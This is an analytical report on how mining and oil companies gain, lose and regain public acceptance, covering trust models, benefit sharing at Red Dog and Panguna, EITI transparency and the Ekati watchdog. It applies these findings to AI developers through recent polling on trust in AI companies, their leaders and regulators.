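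One such attitude is that the environment is fragile, and safe only if people and society change a great deal. McCrea and colleagues found that 46 percent of their respondents held it, and that this outlook was related to views of mining's social license. If it makes people both trust mining companies less and accept mines less, a model that leaves it out will attribute part of its effect to trust. The model will then overestimate d, every indirect effect calculated from d, and how much acceptance a company would gain by earning more trust.

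Much of this evidence also comes from one group of researchers. Moffat, Zhang and McCrea all worked on CSIRO's surveys, and the 2024 survey was carried out by Voconiq, a firm whose founders had developed the approach at CSIRO. Voconiq helps paying customers build relationships with communities, so it has an interest in finding that engagement matters, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

Surveys measure what people say they accept rather than what they do, which is the biggest problem with using them to judge whether acceptance constrains companies. McCrea and colleagues did ask people whether they would oppose the mine, but the mine was imaginary and opposing it took no effort or risk. A national average also gives a farmer beside a mine the same weight as an office worker in a distant city, though the farmer is the one who can block the road. A survey of all Peruvians could have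 entirely missed the few thousand people who stopped a project in Cajamarca.

### What this would mean for AI developers

The model may also apply to AI developers, but this needs testing on opinion about AI. If AI works like mining, people who think a developer listens to them and changes its plans when they object will trust it more, and will therefore be more willing to let it operate. Paying authors or host towns would also help by making the outcome seem fairer. However, Chileans' answers about their own families suggest money for individuals may win less acceptance than benefits people see going to their community.

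Public acceptance of AI developers would depend partly on regulators they don't control. In CSIRO's *Building trust is key to mining's social licence*, Moffat says acceptance requires industry and governments to work together with the wider community. An AI developer that lobbied successfully against safety rules might therefore lose acceptance, because people would have less reason to think anyone could hold it to account. CSIRO gave a similar warning about Chile, where faster approvals might open a mine sooner but could weaken confidence in the law, and conflict might then make the mine harder to run. CSIRO inferred this from its survey and did not test it. Faster permits for data centers could have the same effect.

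In the Australian model, perceived benefits predicted acceptance directly rather than through trust, so a public that distrusted AI companies might still accept them because it found their products useful. The importance of each factor would probably also differ between countries and between kinds of AI. Regional Australians accepted coal, iron ore and technology metals about equally but unconventional gas significantly less, and people may likewise accept a medical model while rejecting one that makes fake videos.

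The model may not transfer well to AI. Australians and Chileans have lived with mining and its regulators for generations, whereas most AI rules are new and many people may not yet have a firm opinion of them. The mining surveys also asked about polluted water and expensive housing, not about a disaster that could affect everyone. An AI version of the model may also need to separate two kinds of trust. *On granting a social license to operate* (Kleene, 2020) extended Moffat and Zhang's model by distinguishing trust in a company's integrity from trust in its competence. People could easily have one without the other in an AI developer, believing that it means well but doubting that it can control what it builds.

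A good test would be to survey the same people several times about the same developers. If those who came to feel better treated did not later become more trusting and accepting, the hypothesis would be wrong for AI, even if single surveys showed strong correlations.

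## How the public sees AI developers

Most Americans doubt that AI companies will act responsibly, and an even larger share doubts that the government can regulate AI effectively. They also use AI more than they did two years ago. Britons are wary too, but opinion is much more favorable in countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil.

Polls on AI tend not to distinguish between attitudes toward the technology, the companies that develop it, the people who run those companies, and the government's ability to control them. Someone can like the technology and distrust its developers, and a pollster who asks only about "AI" will miss the difference.

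### The technology

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited.

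The yearly figures in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) show that nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The total has barely changed since then, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9–11, 2026, 71 percent said so, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it too slow (YouGov, 2026). The poll surveyed 1,549 adult citizens and had a margin of error of 3.5 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* put the figure at 65 percent. The drop probably reflects how unsure respondents were counted rather than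 a change in opinion, since the three answers in the first poll add up to 100 percent and leave no room for them. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer in February, and 16 percent chose it while 63 percent said "too quickly". Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would have been 75 percent.

Answer options matter even more when polls ask whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points, found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39 percent said AI does more harm than good and 52 percent said it does equal amounts of both, an answer Quinnipiac didn't offer. Both pollsters found that views had worsened since 2025, and this trend is more reliable than either percentage.

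General opinion of AI can also shift within weeks. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51 percent unfavorably in September. By October 1–5, 46 percent viewed it favorably and 45 percent unfavorably.

### The companies and their leaders

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 adults in February how confident they were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence, the same as in 2024.

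The public seems to view AI companies more favorably when asked about them by name. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents two sets of polling data from Morning Consult. In a May 6 survey of 1,048 adults, the share who did not trust "AI companies" to use AI responsibly was 14 points larger than the share who did. But when the firm asked in April whether people trusted ten particular AI brands to do the right thing, trust exceeded distrust by an average of 8.5 points. Seventy-three percent of people had no opinion of Anthropic, and 44 percent had none of OpenAI.

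AI companies are unpopular compared with other industries, but not uniquely so. Laughlin ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 brand categories in the United States. On average, 25.5 percent of those who had heard of an AI brand distrusted it, compared with 32.2 percent for tobacco and 25.4 percent for social media. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people are critical of the AI giants. A bad reputation doesn't stop an industry by itself, since tobacco companies still sell cigarettes.

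Polls about AI leaders are harder to interpret. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine tech leaders to act responsibly on AI. For every leader, at least 65 percent said no, TechSpot reported. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 percent, while Elon Musk had 30 percent and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg 29. Gizmodo reported that about 75 percent distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei. News reports differ on OpenAI's Sam Altman. TechSpot reported that 31 percent trusted him, while Gizmodo reported that about 75 percent distrusted him.

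Many of these respondents probably knew little about the person they were judging. In Navigator Research's October poll of adults of all ages, 83 percent were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65 percent with Altman. Opinion among those who knew them was more unfavorable than favorable. Of all adults, 6 percent viewed Amodei favorably and 12 percent unfavorably, while 13 percent viewed Altman favorably and 22 percent unfavorably. Musk and Zuckerberg are far better known, and majorities view both unfavorably. They may therefore shape the public's view of AI leaders more than the heads of the leading developers do.

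People answer similarly when a question names nobody. Only 12 percent of Laughlin's respondents agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so most endorsed neither statement. Later, in October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters did not trust these leaders to decide in society's interest.

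### The government's ability to control them

Americans have less faith in the government than in AI companies. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Laughlin's respondents trusted the federal government less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May (margin of error 2.7 points), and two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately.

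In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. But Navigator Research found that 44 percent of respondents trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 percent on immigration.

The national averages hide large shifts by party. These are the shares with little or no confidence, from Gottfried and colleagues:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
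|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Many people were probably judging whoever was in office, since a Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys. But within each party, confidence in companies moved in the same direction as confidence in government. This fits the mining surveys, in which people who thought regulators could control mining trusted the industry more. Party loyalty could also explain it, if voters see the AI companies as the president's allies.

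### What people think developers have taken

Few pollsters ask directly whether AI companies have taken something without consent or fair return. Most ask about particular harms, and the wording determines how much the answers reveal about whether people feel the companies have taken something unfairly.

Of the things Americans worry about losing to AI, jobs are the most common. Gallup found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, while McClain and Park report 71 percent over twenty. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and only 10 percent were very concerned. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 think they or someone they know has already lost a job to AI, but adds that research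 finds such losses are much rarer than people think.

CBS News asked people why AI companies encourage the use of AI, which comes closer to measuring blame than asking whether people expect fewer jobs. Large majorities said the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they wanted to advance science and medicine or to make tasks simpler.

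Survey results on data use depend heavily on the question. In official British statistics from ONS (2026), 77 percent of adults named the use of personal data without consent as a negative impact of AI. Only 32 percent of Laughlin's American respondents agreed that AI companies train on people's data without clear consent, but that question was about what companies are doing rather than what AI might do. In the same survey, 32 percent said that AI companies threaten creative industries. None of these questions mentions paying writers or artists, so they don't measure the complaint that developers took creative work without paying for it.

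Electricity costs are the main local objection to AI data centers. Quinnipiac University found that 65 percent of Americans would oppose one in their community and 24 percent would support one. Given three possible reasons, 72 percent of opponents chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Nearly half of all adults would therefore oppose a local data center at least partly because of electricity costs.

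Most people also expect the gains from AI to go to a few. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 64 percent thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. In Britain, King's College London found that 65 percent of the public and 58 percent of employers expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. When YouGov asked Britons about a tax on work done by AI, supporters outnumbered opponents even among Conservative voters, by 38 percent to 27.

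The best measure of whether people feel they are losing a say comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Five percent said they do, 47 percent said they don't, and 46 percent didn't know enough to answer. The trend tables of Quinnipiac University (2026) show a shift from undecided to unfavorable views since a year earlier, when 5 percent said they do, 37 percent said they don't, and 54 percent didn't know enough.

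Laughlin's survey is the most useful for ranking grievances because the same people answered questions about all of them. The most common complaint, at 39 percent, was that people have used AI companies' products to spread misinformation or fake content, which isn't a form of taking. Threats to jobs came next, at 38 percent. Misuse of personal data, training without clear consent, putting profit before the public good, having too much influence, and wasting electricity and water were all between 29 and 33 percent. The sample of about 1,000 is too small to rank complaints that differ by only a few points. Among the things people think AI companies are taking, jobs probably come first and the rest are roughly equal.

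There is less evidence on how strongly people feel. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 25 percent were very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. More seem to have firmly given up on shared gains, which 48 percent of Democrats, 40 percent of independents and 31 percent of Republicans called "very unlikely". Those answers show how sure people are of a forecast, not how angry they are about it. Job worries are more intense among people with more to lose. Sixty percent of adults under 30 and 56 percent of people with family incomes below $50,000 were at least somewhat worried about jobs they rely on.

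The same poll included a rough measure of distributional fairness: whether people thought AI's gains would reach everyone. Of those who thought this likely, 55 percent were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, while 69 percent of those who thought it unlikely were pessimistic. The direction matches the mining surveys, but the two questions partly overlap, because someone who expects AI to turn out badly is unlikely to expect everyone to benefit from it.

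None of these polls applies the mining path model to AI companies, and there may be no study that does. Different polls cover parts of the model. Quinnipiac's question on whose interests developers represent resembles procedural fairness, YouGov's question on shared gains resembles distributional fairness, and Pew asks about confidence in government and in companies. But fitting a path model requires the same people to answer all of these questions, plus one about whether they accept what the companies do. Without such a survey, we can't tell whether fair treatment matters as much for AI as it seems to for mining.

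### Where opinion is favorable

American distrust is unusual by world standards. The National (2026) reported that a late 2025 study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that Americans trusted and accepted AI less than people in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. The figures below, from Laughlin, show the percentage who trust it minus the percentage who don't, and the change in that difference between April 2025 and April 2026.

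| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 |
| Indonesia | 54.8 | +11.0 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 |
| France | 19.9 | +4.7 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 |

Nigeria had the highest score, 80.4. Even in Canada, slightly more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it, so AI developers look better on this measure than in questions about "AI companies". People in different countries may also use the answer scale differently, so the changes over time are more reliable than the gaps between countries.

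People in India or Brazil may see AI mainly as a way to get ahead, or they may have read less about layoffs and data centers. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but they do show that people don't automatically distrust the technology itself.

Favorable opinion abroad has limited value to a developer that is unpopular at home. It can bring OpenAI customers in India, but people there don't vote for Congress or decide whether Michigan approves a power line.

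### Unfamiliarity, bad communication or broken trust

One explanation that suits the industry is that people distrust AI because they are unfamiliar with it. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, found that nearly half of its UK respondents had never used AI at work or at home, and that people who were more confident about using it had different attitudes toward it. If unfamiliarity is the cause, training and experience should make people more trusting.

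Quinnipiac University asked people how much they knew about AI, which allows a rough test:

| How much people say they know about AI | AI will do more good than harm in daily life | Very concerned about AI | Its leaders represent my interests | Its leaders don't represent my interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 50% | 9% | 64% |
| A good amount | 40% | 39% | 7% | 55% |
| Just some | 33% | 35% | 3% | 43% |
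| Hardly anything | 22% | 31% | 1% | 29% |

People who rate their own knowledge of AI more highly are more likely to find it useful, as the unfamiliarity theory predicts. They are also more likely to be very concerned, and to say that the people leading its development don't represent them. This last difference is partly because people who say they know little tend not to answer the question. Among those who gave an opinion, people who rated themselves well informed were slightly more favorable to developers, but even those who claimed to know a great deal said by seven to one that developers don't represent them. Only about 200 people claimed to know that much.

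Changes over time fit less well with the theory that familiarity builds trust. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64 percent in 2024, yet their views became more negative in the past year. Trust fell most among adults under 30, of whom 20 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30 percent a year earlier. YouGov concluded from British polls in December 2025 that "exposure to AI has not built trust". CBS News found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity might be the reason. But in Quinnipiac University's poll two months earlier, the youngest adults were the most likely to expect job losses.

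Another diagnosis is that the industry has explained itself badly. Tangermann (2026), a critic of the companies, says in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* that they had an attractive story about freeing people from drudgery but ruined it with fearmongering. Some evidence supports this. The public seems to overestimate how many jobs AI has already destroyed, most people have no settled opinion of most AI brands, and general favorability recovered within a month last autumn. Better information could plausibly change some minds.

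It's unclear whether better communication would improve public attitudes toward the industry. Many fears come from developers' own predictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs, and a worker who fears AI because of that warning hasn't misunderstood it. Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued in July 2026 that policy, not public relations, will determine whether young people trust AI.

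Amodei's own diagnosis, a crisis of trust, also suggests that public relations would do little to help. In an August 2026 post on X, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*). He thinks people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He said people would dismiss an advertisement claiming that AI could cure cancer, but that actually curing cancer would work.

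The CBS News findings on motives support his description of the mood, and there is also some support for his remedy. Laughlin's respondents were most hopeful about healthcare, where those who expected AI to have a positive effect over five years outnumbered those who expected a negative one by 14 points. Yet only 15 percent agreed that AI companies are helping to solve important societal problems, so a cure could impress many people.

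But medical breakthroughs would not resolve every objection. They would not show that the gains are widely shared, give people a say over risks, or lower electricity bills. Not all opposition comes from distrust, either. Someone who believes what Amodei says about the dangers of AI may oppose his company for that reason. His diagnosis probably fits people who suspect they are being deceived better than people who fear that AI companies will deliver what they promise.

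### Why use can grow while trust falls

Pew found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, although the question changed slightly. Laughlin reports almost the same growth. Average net trust in AI brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Attitudes toward AI in general worsened more sharply, with 36 percent of Americans saying in May 2026 that they did not trust AI at all, up from 27 percent the previous August.

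People can use a chatbot without trusting its developer. To use one for a letter or a recipe, they only need to think it will help, and they can check the result. Trusting the developer means believing that the company will behave well in matters they can't check. Laughlin's respondents trusted themselves to use AI responsibly by a margin of 16 points but distrusted AI companies.

Use isn't always a free choice either. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, where an employer may expect it. Sixty percent of all adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In a June survey of 2,055 British adults (King's College London, 2026), 70 percent said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Forty-two percent deliberately limited their use, mostly because of concerns about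 privacy and security.

Refusing to use AI also achieves little, since one customer who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on OpenAI. This may help explain why 35 percent of Americans with an unfavorable view of AI told Navigator Research that they use it anyway. In Britain, half the population uses AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

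National averages can also show use rising and trust falling without anyone becoming a distrustful user, if more people use AI while those who avoid it grow more hostile. But Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that use was leveling off among Generation Z, the teenagers and people in their twenties who have also soured on AI the fastest. The share of them who said AI made them excited fell from 36 to 22 percent in a year, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

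All this weakens the claim that distrust constrains developers through their customers. Distrust has not stopped Americans from using AI more, and a developer concerned only with consumer sales could ignore these polls. The claim is more plausible for voters and host towns, because people can oppose a data center or support strict regulation while still using a chatbot, which is much easier than giving it up. But AI competes with other issues for public attention. When ONS asked Britons in June about the most important issues facing the country, the top answers were the cost of living, the health service and the economy.

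## Which concessions restored acceptance in mining and oil

Mining and oil companies have been most successful at keeping or regaining acceptance when they changed a project that people objected to, or committed to rules and inspectors they could not easily drop. Payments have a mixed record. The evidence for openness is modest and mostly concerns trust in politicians.

Acceptance can seem to return for different reasons. People may trust the company again, or they may have stopped protesting because they are tired or depend on its wages. The company may also behave better while people still distrust it. An end to protests can be enough for a company that only wants to keep operating, but people who drink from the river below a mine need the company to behave better.

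### Forty-seven cases compared

*How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?* (Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues, 2021) compared 47 published cases from 25 countries. Most were mines, but they also included pulp mills, hydropower projects and a seal hunt. One person read the reports on each case and scored the case on ten conditions, such as economic benefits, compensation, consultation, press coverage and protests.

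The possible scores were 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. On consultation, a company scored 0 if it reported only what the law required or tried to persuade people, 0.67 if it shared relevant information without actively taking up feedback, and 1 if it shared information openly and adopted the feedback. The same scale was used for the outcome, which was whether a project kept its license. A project scored 1 if people approved of it, 0.67 if they merely accepted it, 0.33 if its license was under threat, and 0 if it had lost its license or never had one.

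The method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, treats each score as the degree to which a case belongs to a group, such as "projects with good consultation". A combination of conditions is sufficient if projects that have it also keep their license. The measure of sufficiency is:

sufficiency = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of x

Here x is a project's score for the combination, which is the lowest of its scores on the separate conditions. Its score for the outcome is y, and min(x, y) is the smaller of the two. These are three invented projects:

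| Project | Good consultation and little press coverage (x) | Kept its license (y) | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.67 | 2.34 | 1.34 |

Sufficiency is 1.34 ÷ 1.67, or 0.80. Project B lowers this score because its license was weaker than its conditions would predict. Project C doesn't lower it, because a combination can be sufficient without being the only way to keep a license. Project C does lower the necessity score, which we get by dividing by the sum of y instead. That score is 1.34 ÷ 2.34, or 0.57.

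Dumbrell and colleagues counted a condition as necessary only if it scored at least 0.9, and no single condition for keeping or losing a social license did. Economic benefits (0.87) and adequate consultation (0.85) came closest for keeping one. This result depends on using graded scores, because when the researchers reduced them to yes or no, all 11 projects that had kept their license had both conditions.

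The study found that a social license was sustained when economic benefits outweighed the costs, consultation was adequate, press coverage was low, and there were either few protests or no well-defined and enforced private property rights. This combination had a sufficiency score of 0.91, while a simpler one, consultation with little press coverage, scored 0.92. One sentence in the paper lists compensation instead of consultation, but the formulas and the conclusion list consultation, so the study doesn't show that compensation is part of the combination.

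The finding on property rights seems odd because clear rights might be expected to prevent disputes. Dumbrell and colleagues think it reflects the kind of dispute that people call a social license issue. They also note that where nobody enforces rights, people may have little power to withhold a license. Some of the 11 successes could therefore be places where objecting was useless.

The condition "few protests" is nearly the same as the outcome, since people rarely protest a project they accept. Press coverage has a similar problem because conflict attracts reporters. The result held, with slightly lower sufficiency, when the analysis was rerun without either condition. That leaves benefits and consultation, which a company can influence.

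Of those two, consultation separated successes from failures better:

| Condition | Projects that had it | Of these, kept their license | Projects without it | Of these, kept their license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits that outweighed costs | 32 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Adequate consultation | 17 | 11 | 30 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the projects with good economic benefits were still in trouble. But these figures can't show that consultation won people over. Consulting is easier when a project doesn't bother people much, and the same person scored both the consultation and the outcome.

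Of the 36 projects in the study whose license was threatened or lost, only 12 were delayed, scaled back or stopped by the company or by new regulation. In all but one of these cases, the company had not paid sufficient compensation. Dumbrell and colleagues infer that companies may be able to pay adequate compensation instead of changing their behavior, since people may tolerate pollution if they are paid for it.

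The study compares snapshots of projects. It includes a mine in Argentina that gained a social license and then lost it, but no project that lost one and regained it. Histories of individual projects are more useful for understanding how a license is regained, though they are harder to generalize from.

### Publishing what companies pay

The best-known attempt at openness is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in 2003 and whose members are countries rather than companies. In each member country, oil, gas and mining companies report what they paid the government, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the figures. A national group of government, company and civil society representatives oversees the work, and outside assessors check whether the country meets the international standard.

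*The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and trust in politicians* reports that 53 countries had committed to the EITI by 2019 and that 42 of them complied. Countries took an average of 17 months to go from a public promise to formal candidacy, and about four more years to comply.

Disclosure might either build trust or destroy it. In Nigeria, the reports uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing payments, and citizens could conclude either that their leaders were thieves or that someone was finally checking. Clare Short, a former head of the initiative, argued that trust improved because people learned which loopholes needed closing. The government also began to recover some of the money. Critics reply that governments can pick friendly members for the national group and satisfy foreign donors without changing much.

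The study compares trust across developing countries from 2007 to 2016. Its simplest useful version tests whether trust in a country rose after it reached a given stage of membership, allowing for changes common to all countries in each year. Neither promising to join nor becoming a candidate made a detectable difference. Trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher after countries reached compliance, or roughly 0.2 points on a seven-point scale on which the average country scored 2.7.

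A government that complies with the initiative may already be cleaning up its affairs, in which case trust would have risen anyway. To deal with this, the study uses a neighboring country's commitment to the initiative as an instrument, meaning something that makes a country more likely to join but affects trust in no other way. Governments often copy their neighbors. The study predicts each country's chance of membership from its neighbors' commitments and, in some versions, other facts about the country, then estimates how trust varies with that predicted chance. This method gave larger estimates for compliance, from 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations.

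There are good reasons to doubt the larger estimates. The raw correlation between having a committed neighbor and being compliant is about −0.05, so other variables may account for most of the prediction's strength. Versions that used neighbors' candidacy or compliance did not predict membership. A neighbor's reforms might also affect trust directly, for example if donors were pressing a whole region to fight corruption. That would violate the requirement that an instrument affect trust only through membership.

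The measure of trust is a bigger limitation because it comes from a survey in which business executives rated the ethical standards of politicians. Executives may know more than most people about bribes, but their ratings may not reflect how much the villagers who block roads trust politicians.

People can also come to trust politicians more without trusting companies more. A farmer could decide that the minister no longer steals the royalties and still believe that the mine poisons his well. Disclosure might help a company indirectly, since people in the mining surveys who had confidence in governance were more accepting of mining, but this study didn't test that. The study does suggest that a promise of openness achieves little until a country delivers on it. The next section describes randomized experiments, which give better evidence on the effect of information alone.

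### When a payment is a right and when it is a bribe

Companies offer benefit sharing more readily than any other concession, and people have reacted to it in opposite ways. At the Red Dog zinc mine in northwestern Alaska, the Iñupiat owners of the land invited a company to mine there on negotiated terms. At the Panguna copper mine on Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, landowners who had received payments for years shut the mine down.

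NANA, a corporation whose shareholders are Iñupiat from the region, owned the land at Red Dog and could refuse a mine there. In 1982 it signed an agreement with the Canadian company Cominco, now Teck, that raises NANA's share of net proceeds in steps to half. The agreement also covered hunting and gave the owners some control over the work. A committee from the two nearest villages, Noatak and Kivalina, advises on the road and on shipping, and trucks stop when caribou are crossing.

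Even there, not everyone accepted the mine. Residents of Kivalina, which draws its drinking water from a river downstream of the mine, sued in 2004 over polluted discharges and settled in 2008. NANA represents thousands of shareholders across the region, most of whom don't drink from that river.

At Canada's Ekati diamond mine, the company signed separate benefit agreements with four Indigenous groups. According to Ross (2003) in *The Independent Environmental Watchdog*, the principle is that the company compensates the communities affected by the mine with benefits worked out with each of them. The terms are confidential, which may make bargaining easier, but outsiders can't judge whether the deals were fair and the communities can't compare them.

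Alaska's dividend works differently, because the state pays it and every eligible resident gets the same amount. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a savings fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 a person. Legislators had wanted to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down.

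People soon regarded the dividend as theirs. When politicians asked voters in 1999 whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 percent said no. Governors and legislators have since cut the dividend and fought over its size, so even a popular entitlement can be cut when a state runs short of money.

This is strong evidence that Alaskans support the dividend, but weak evidence that the dividend makes them accept oil companies. The checks come from the state, and Alaskans also benefit from the industry through jobs and the absence of a state income tax. Researchers cannot easily separate these effects because every resident is eligible for the dividend, which leaves no comparison group.

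The Panguna mine was legal and paid royalties, rent and compensation. Australia governed Bougainville when the planning began, and under its law the state, not the landowners, owned the minerals. Many Bougainvilleans never accepted this. In 1969 police used tear gas and batons against villagers at Rorovana who were resisting the loss of land to the mine's port. Production started in 1972, under a company controlled by a forerunner of Rio Tinto.

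The royalty was 1.25 percent of the value of exports, and landowners received 5 percent of the royalty, or $625 for every $1 million of copper and gold exported. They also received compensation for land and damage, partly through a trust fund, but younger landowners accused the older men who ran the fund of looking after themselves. Meanwhile, waste rock and tailings, the ground-up remains of processed ore, filled the river valley below.

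In 1988 Francis Ona, who led the younger landowners, demanded 10 billion kina in compensation. The landowners then rejected the findings of government consultants on the mine's environmental effects. Ona's followers blew up power pylons, and the mine closed in May 1989. The civil war that followed lasted almost ten years and killed thousands of people, by some estimates as many as 20,000. The payments may have helped keep the mine open for 17 years, but they didn't make people accept it.

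The size of the payment mattered, but several other factors also seem to affect whether people accept a payment as a right or resent it as a bribe.

The first is ownership. Everyone agreed that NANA's shareholders owned what they were selling, and Alaska's constitution reserves the state's natural resources for the benefit of its people. At Panguna, the company and the government treated payment as compensation for inconvenience. Landowners thought their land and minerals were being taken, so a larger payment would not have settled who had the right to decide.

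The timing of payments also matters. Money that people negotiate before work begins is a price they can turn down, but money a company offers after a protest has started can look like a reward for silence. This is one reason to be cautious about Saline Township's $14 million settlement, which it agreed to while facing a lawsuit.

People also care who decides what each of them gets. Alaskans don't have to please an oil company to receive the dividend. When payments pass through a few leaders, or a manager can withdraw them, recipients have a reason to suspect one another. At Panguna that suspicion split the landowners by generation, and those who had gained least from the payments led the revolt.

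Finally, a payment looks more like a bribe when a company offers it instead of fixing the harm. At the Red Dog mine, the landowners received money and a say over the mine's trucks and ships. At Panguna, the company made payments while mine waste continued to fill the river downstream.

These conclusions come from comparing a few very different places. Bougainville also had a separate ethnic identity and an independence movement, so fairer payments might not have prevented the war.

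### A watchdog at a diamond mine

Ekati, in the Northwest Territories, was Canada's first diamond mine. A federal panel reviewed the plans from 1994 to 1996 and recommended approval with conditions. In January 1997 the mining company BHP, the federal government and the territorial government signed a binding environmental agreement, which set up a watchdog, the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. According to the agency, the agreement was meant to address environmental concerns that existing law did not cover.

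The agency has seven directors. Four Indigenous bodies appoint one each, and the two governments and the company jointly appoint the other three after consulting Indigenous governments. No director may be an employee of the company or of a government. The company pays the agency's core costs, based on a yearly plan and budget. The parties have disputed its funding, and agreements mediated in 2006 and 2008 still constrain the budget.

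The agency reviews the company's monitoring programs, their results and its management plans, and can commission outside experts to check them. It also comments on the regulators, takes part in licensing hearings and publishes an annual report. It can't issue orders, but the company or the governments must respond to its annual recommendations. The confidential benefit agreements are outside its remit.

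Ross, a founding member, gives an example of how this changed the company's conduct. Treated sewage and other nutrients were entering Kodiak Lake, next to the mine's living quarters. The agency's fisheries expert noticed in the monitoring data that oxygen under the winter ice was falling fast, though it was still at a safe level. He told the company, which diverted the sewage and aerated the lake before the water could become deadly to fish.

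The agency also said publicly that mining operations in the area were harming wolverines. Poor waste management was attracting the animals, and staff had relocated or destroyed 16 of them since 1998. The agency reported that BHP had improved its handling of waste by 2002. Ross was judging an organization he belonged to, but the events are specific, which makes them much stronger evidence than a general claim of success.

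Northern Environmental Research & Development Service's *IEMA External Review Findings & Conclusions* (2021) is the most recent evaluation of the agency. The consultants heard from 17 people in Indigenous organizations, government, regulatory boards, similar watchdogs and the mining company. Nobody gave the agency a negative rating on any of seven themes. On its environmental work, 12 of the 14 ratings were "excellent". Participants agreed that its advice had improved environmental outcomes, though they also credited other bodies.

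The agency commissioned the review and approved its framework, and the agency's executive director was one of the 17. Most of the others dealt with the agency as part of their jobs. Their views are good evidence that professionals, including those who advise Indigenous governments, trusted the agency and that its existence freed them for other work. These views are little evidence of whether the public trusted the mine.

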